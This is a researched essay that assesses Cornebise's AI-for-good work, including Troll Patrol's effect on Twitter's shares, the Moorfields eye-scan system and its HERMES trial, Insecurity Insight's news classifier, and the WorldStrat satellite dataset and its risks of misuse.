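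The number of tweets that volunteers labelled also differs between the press release (228,000) and the full findings (288,000). The lower figure is more plausible because the team had prepared only 275,000 tweets. Neither error changes the conclusion that black women received far more abuse, but both are the kind of mistake Cornebise was worried about.

### The fall in Twitter's shares

Cornebise was less careful in describing the project's impact. In his 2019 slides he wrote that Twitter's share price fell 13% "overnight", a loss of $2.5 billion. On the podcast in 2022 he said it fell 16%, a loss of $5 billion, and recovered within a few weeks. He said the loss put online abuse into a unit that executives understand, though lowering the price had never been the aim.

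Amnesty International (2018) released the study on 18 December. Twitter's shares fell two days later, when Citron Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, cited the study in a note calling the company "uninvestable". They dropped by as much as 13.4% during the day (Sparks, *Why Twitter Stock Was Slammed Thursday*) and closed 11.05% down (Osterland, 2018, *Is Twitter the 'Harvey Weinstein of Social Media?'*). With about 760 million shares in issue at roughly $33 each, the company had lost about $2.8 billion in market value by the close.

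His 2019 figures were therefore close, although 13% was the day's low point. The 2022 figures were too high, unless he had a longer period in mind. He was right about the recovery. *Twitter Shares Tank Despite Big Revenue and Profit Gains* (Reisinger, 2019) gives figures that put the price at about $34 on 6 February, slightly higher than before Citron's note.

The study can't account for the whole fall. The US central bank had raised interest rates the day before, and Bloomberg (2018) reported that fears of a government shutdown were pulling the market down. An index of 60 companies that Osterland followed lost 2.13%. Twitter investors were probably already nervous, since the shares had just lost almost 7% on unrelated security news (NDTV, *Twitter Warns Of "Unusual Activity" From China, Saudi; Shares Fall 7%*, 2018).

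Citron's part in the fall makes the drop even harder to interpret. The firm had set a target price of $35 in January 2018 and $52 in August, then cut it to $20 in the December note. Benzinga reported that Citron changed its mind again about a month later because congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was attracting people to Twitter.

In June 2026 a jury convicted Citron's founder, Andrew Left, on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on several others, according to The American Bazaar's *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* (2026). He said he would appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleged that he published commentary to move prices briefly and then traded on the movement, and listed Twitter among the securities involved. The verdict does not establish that the December note was fraudulent,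 but a share price that moved on Citron's commentary and soon recovered is a poor measure of how seriously investors took the abuse of women.

Changes at Twitter would be better evidence. On 12 December 2018 the company published figures that Amnesty had been requesting, its first on how it enforced its rules. That was six days before Troll Patrol came out, so any credit belongs mainly to Amnesty's earlier campaigning.

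### How the advice has aged

Cornebise's firmest statement about the limits of AI has not held up well. He told Ziemer (2020), in *A new approach to creating tech for good*, that humans must always stay in the loop and that full automation "would lead to failure and cause damage". His example was the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. He said it showed how hard it is to make technology that works in a controlled environment work on real roads. He also pointed out that the car's human supervisor was the one facing criminal charges. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure partly caused by the machine.

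The point about blame is good, but the crash is odd evidence for keeping a human in the loop, because the car had one. It is better evidence against asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs them.

Driverless taxis have since carried passengers in several American cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the taxi company Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars drive only in areas it has chosen. Remote staff can also advise them, so some humans remain involved. Still, the general prediction Cornebise made from one early failure was wrong for city taxis.

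His advice to tell partners what isn't feasible has a similar weakness. AI now improves so fast that such a judgment can go out of date within months, and Stable Diffusion had already surprised Cornebise himself in 2022. An adviser who turns a charity down should therefore say which test the model failed and when, so that somebody can repeat it. A current model would very likely beat Troll Patrol's 50% precision, but better technology can't settle the experts' disagreement about what counts as abuse.

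*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, a 2023 paper that Cornebise co-authored with Small, Vendrov and others, examines what large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could do for Polis. Polis is an online tool for public consultations, in which people write short statements and vote on one another's. The researchers ran pilot experiments with Anthropic's model Claude and thought it very promising for summarising what participants had said. They also reported that the summaries suffered because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and they discussed the risks of using such models in politics and ways to reduce them. Models can now take in far more text, so that limit has largely gone, but whether a summary treats a minority's views fairly remains an open question for every new model.

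Reliability also needs a separate test from ability. A demonstration usually shows a single try, and a model that classifies a report correctly once may get it wrong when somebody runs it again or rewords the report slightly. A charity that plans to run a model on thousands of reports a week needs to measure how often that happens on its own reports.

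## Getting a system into use and taking responsibility afterwards

A model can do well in a careful test and still never help anybody. Cornebise gives the example of the eye-scan project he began at DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital. It led to a paper in *Nature Medicine*, but in 2022 he said on the podcast *Learning Bayesian Statistics* that it had not led to a product or had the impact he wanted.

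### The Moorfields eye scans

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) builds a three-dimensional picture of the retina from reflected infrared light. Cornebise said a scanner cost about £30,000, compared with millions for an MRI machine, so his team expected OCT to spread to high-street opticians. Many opticians would need help reading the scans. A program that told them which customers should go to hospital, and how soon, could save people's sight.

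*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two neural networks. The first, trained on 877 scans, turns a scan into a map of tissue types. To save labour, people outlined the tissue on only about three of the 128 slices in each training scan. The second network, trained on 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. Scanners from different makers produce different-looking images, but with this design engineers only need to retrain the first network for a new machine.

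The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients, whose later medical records showed the right referral. Using the scan alone, the system was wrong for 5.5% of them. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, a difference from the system too small to show which was better, and the other six did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them roughly matched the system. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent care.

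These were hospital patients, though, and the opticians' customers would be different. DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease*, which announced the results, said the company wanted the system "to be used in real treatment", but that somebody would first have to turn the research into a product, run clinical trials and get regulatory approval. If trials validated the technology, Moorfields could use it free at 30 sites for an initial five years.

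Four years later, Cornebise said the algorithms were still not in use at opticians. He had learned to ask how an algorithm would reach the people who would use it, who would be involved and what their incentives are. Pearse Keane, the project's clinical lead at Moorfields, describes some of the steps in Eye on Optics' *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*. Experimental code has to become a medical device, so engineers must rewrite it until every line is reliable and documented, then collect evidence from different regions. Researchers get little credit for this work. Cornebise had left DeepMind two years before the paper came out, so he is a better source on the project's aims than on the company's later decisions.

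### What happened at the opticians

Researchers led from Moorfields eventually tried the system on opticians' scans in HERMES, a British trial that recruited patients between 2021 and 2023. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. A longer account, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), adds that even among the two makes of scanner the model supported, 30% of images had an unsuitable size or format.

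The model recommended referral for 96% of the patients who needed it, but also for 80% of those who didn't. The 80% figure is imprecise because, judging by its margin of error, it appears to be based on only 35 patients, 28 of whom the model would have sent to hospital unnecessarily. The model was less accurate than hospital specialists, and about as accurate as the opticians in deciding which cases were urgent.

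This result looks much worse than the 2018 one, probably in part because the trial tested something different. The specialists in HERMES considered each patient's history and preferences, while the model used only the scan and fixed referral rules. Every referral it made was correct under those rules. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably about when a patient should go to hospital, although the model also missed about a third of the diagnoses that the specialists made.

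A simpler technology succeeded in the trial. Thirteen practices sent their scans over a digital link to hospital specialists, who replied within 48 hours, while thirteen others referred patients in the usual way. In the usual system, 24 of 38 urgent referrals were unnecessary, compared with one of 27 with the link. In June 2026 the British government announced £20 million for digital referrals from opticians to hospitals (Department of Health and Social Care, *Millions to get faster eye care on the high street*, 2026). Following Cornebise's advice to find the right depth of technology would have meant choosing the link over his own project.

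Commercial AI for reading OCT scans exists. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026) tested a product with European approval that recommends whether a patient with one form of macular degeneration needs another injection. They compared its recommendations with specialists' decisions in 429 examinations in Germany. Current AI devices for macular disease have approval only to support a clinician's decision, according to Eye News' *AI can identify treatment gaps for patients with macular disease, study shows*. An undated interview in Eye News reports that Scotland's screening programme for diabetic eye disease has used AI for a decade. At the time of the interview, no other part of the National Health Service used eye AI in routine care, though several trials were under way.

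### Why prototypes get abandoned

If a hospital and one of the world's richest companies could not get a system into opticians' shops, volunteers at a weekend hackathon have little chance of getting theirs into use. In his 2019 slides, Cornebise described GitHub as "a cemetery". Code needs continual maintenance, and somebody has to pay for the server, update the program when other software changes, and help users who can't open a file. Hackathon volunteers rarely promise to do this work, and the charity may have nobody who can.

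Microsoft's AI for Good team had reached a similar view by 2021. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good*, Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021) wrote that press releases, blog posts and promising results far outnumbered working systems "doing good". They blamed the "last mile", the work of getting a finished model into daily use, because neither charities nor research groups usually specialise in engineering. Projects also lack a business model to pay for upkeep. Most are one-off collaborations, so the corrections that staff make to a model's output are seldom used to retrain it.

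Kshirsagar and colleagues found that getting a tool adopted is harder than installing it, since adoption depends on people outside the technical team. They advise measuring the time a tool saves instead of relying on accuracy scores. For instance, a program that sorts wildlife photographs can fill in the most common species in advance, which saves the reviewer many keystrokes. A designer who has watched reviewers work is more likely to think of this shortcut than a researcher who has only seen the photographs. Kshirsagar and colleagues also warned that programs that identify animals with over 90% precision can do much worse with cameras in new places, a problem that later affected HERMES. Developers should therefore test them on locations missing from the training data.

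Cornebise's answer was the reusable products he described to Ziemer in 2020. He hoped "the promise of solutions at scale" would bring in new funding. Sharing a tool makes sense because ten charities can together pay for an engineer that none could afford alone. But promising funders scale before the product exists is also how hype starts, and a shared tool still needs a lot of adapting for each user.

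### Four months at Insecurity Insight

In *Operationalizing AI for Good*, Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an unusually frank account of getting a system into use. They noticed that only one of twelve papers accepted for a 2021 conference's theme on language technology for social good mentioned deployment. Their team, at the AI company Dataminr, built a classifier for Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks violence affecting aid workers, hospitals and schools. The organisation's experts already used a simple classifier to find relevant news in English, but they wanted to find more events, add French and Arabic, and start covering attacks on food supplies.

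Insecurity Insight had few experts to read articles and hardly any engineers. The model had to run on the organization's existing server, which had 8 gigabytes of memory, so the team compared only fairly small language models. The team ran the new system alongside the old one for two weeks before switching over.

Insecurity Insight had wanted the model to catch at least 85% of relevant articles. The rehearsal showed that, with a large new source of news, this would increase the experts' English reading from 46 articles a week to 951, so the partners agreed on a stricter setting that would flag about 367. Around 90% of those would be relevant, but the model would find only about 40% of the relevant articles available. A research team working alone would probably not have chosen a setting that misses most relevant articles, but the experts could not have read the rest.

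Abilov and colleagues looked at the system again four months after launch. The experts were reviewing 171 articles a week, up from 54, and confirming 154 as relevant, up from 43. They found 3.6 times as many relevant articles for 3.2 times the labelling work. Each article they reviewed was only about 13% more likely to be relevant than before, so most of the gain came from giving them more to read. The model was flagging 496 articles a week, which suggests that the experts got through about a third.

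The food-security part failed. The model had scored 0.68 for English articles in testing but scored 0.01 in use, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The team traced this to unclear instructions, which had led the experts to label such articles inconsistently or not at all. The model may have been better than its score, but the labels were too unreliable to tell.

In the last month of data, the share of flagged articles that were relevant also dropped in all three languages. Abilov and colleagues attribute this to changes in the news. They gave Insecurity Insight a way to monitor the model and a procedure for retraining it. Cornebise asked for this sort of sustainability plan, but an organisation with very few engineers has to carry it out.

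### Element AI's long-term commitments

Partners can avoid some of this burden if a technology company continues to work with them. In the press release that Amnesty International (2018) issued with Troll Patrol, Cornebise said that Element AI took "a sober approach to AI" and made "long-term commitments" to the organisations it helped. Taking the project's model offline after three weeks did not break that promise, because the model was only a demonstration.

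Cornebise left in 2019, and the team had closed by May 2020, at most 17 months after the promise of long-term commitments. ServiceNow, an American software company, didn't agree to buy Element AI until that November, so it can't be blamed for closing the team.

Cornebise probably meant what he said, but he could not commit a start-up that depended on investors and business customers to it. Moorfields had taught him to ask who is involved in getting a system into use and what they stand to gain, and that question applied equally to his employer. A charity that relies on donated engineers should settle early who will own the data and code, and who will pay for the server if the company leaves.

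Moorfields did better on this point. DeepMind had spent heavily on cleaning and labelling the hospital's scans, and Moorfields owned the improved database. By 2018 hospital researchers had used it in nine other studies. Opticians never got their product, but Moorfields could also use the trained model for non-commercial research, which probably helped make the HERMES trial possible.

### From super-resolution to WorldStrat

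Cornebise went further in his later satellite work by making the data available to everyone. His Element AI team had tried to sharpen free images of Darfur with a technique called super-resolution. Such a program learns from examples that pair blurry images with a sharp one of the same place, and the sharp images are expensive.

In 2022 he released WorldStrat, a collection of such pairs, with Ivan Oršolić and Freddie Kalaitzis, who had worked with him at Element AI. *Open High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Cornebise et al., 2022) describes nearly 10,000 square kilometres of images from about 4,000 places. Each place has one commercial image, with detail down to 1.5 metres per pixel, and 16 free ones at 10 metres. The European Space Agency funded the project and paid for the right to redistribute the commercial images.

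They chose about half of the area to represent the world's landscapes. A random choice would have produced many images of moss and lichen and very few of anything rare. Equal numbers of every landscape would have ignored how common each one is. As a compromise, they made the number of images of each type proportional to the cube root of its share, so a landscape 1,000 times as widespread as another gets 10 times as many images.

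The other half shows places that such collections usually leave out. The UN refugee agency's data supplied 1,000 settlements, a mining-detection project 40 sites of illegal mining, and Amnesty 22 sites, including prisons, barracks and mass graves. Charities that ask for help with satellite images often hear that existing models were not trained on images of their kind of landscape.

Anyone may use the commercial images for non-commercial purposes, and the code, labels and free images for any purpose if they give credit. The files are on Zenodo, an archive backed by the physics laboratory CERN, so they should remain available whatever happens to the authors' employers. Corrections still depend on the three authors, whose promise to maintain the collection "like every academic" is a modest guarantee, though Cornebise also gave a permanent email address in case he changed jobs.

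WorldStrat did not solve Amnesty's problem. Its example programs try to sharpen images from 10 metres per pixel to about 3, less than the fivefold improvement Amnesty needed for Darfur. The results varied far more between images than between programs, and the authors concluded that the field needed better algorithms. WorldStrat did make it much cheaper for others to look for them.

### A camera count for a court

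A project can have an effect without leaving software to maintain. Thousands of volunteers helped Amnesty count public surveillance cameras in New York by labelling images, and Cornebise and a few others did the statistical analysis. He said on the podcast that the numbers went into a visualisation of how much surveillance people might be under, and into Amnesty's legal proceedings against the New York Police Department. He also said that Amnesty won a ruling in August 2022 that forced the police to publish more about their surveillance.

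He didn't say how far the count influenced the court, and a dispute over police records may depend mainly on disclosure law. Even so, an estimate like this can be useful without a server, a retraining plan or a designer, because it has to withstand the other side's lawyers only once. Kshirsagar and colleagues say that running a model a single time takes the least engineering but may have no lasting impact. A court order is an exception, because it can bind the police long after the analysts have finished their work.

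### Answering for misuse

Making work last also gives other people more time to misuse it. Cornebise said on the podcast that scientists and statisticians are responsible for how their tools are used. In 2019, when he published the slides of his useR! talk, he and his colleagues removed a high-resolution video of their Darfur results because it could reveal where villages were. They replaced it with low-resolution screenshots, which still showed that the method worked.

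The decision was harder for WorldStrat, which would be useless without its images. Cornebise and his co-authors consulted outside human-rights experts, who pointed to a map of Syrian torture centres that Human Rights Watch had published in 2012. People living near those centres had stressed that local forces already knew about them, so publication added little danger and brought worldwide attention. The researchers decided to publish WorldStrat mainly because its information was already available elsewhere.

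That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because collecting scattered information in one place makes it easier to use, which was the point of the project. In a standard questionnaire, Cornebise and his co-authors also wrote that they knew of no tasks for which the dataset should not be used. That answer is surprising from Cornebise, who says that even a stick has harmful uses. Armies with their own satellites would gain little from a program that sharpens free images of remote settlements, but it might help a militia a lot, and a ban on commercial use would not stop the militia from using it.

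He could have released the Darfur video later if the danger had passed, but WorldStrat can't be withdrawn, because people have their own copies and Zenodo keeps old versions online even after a correction.
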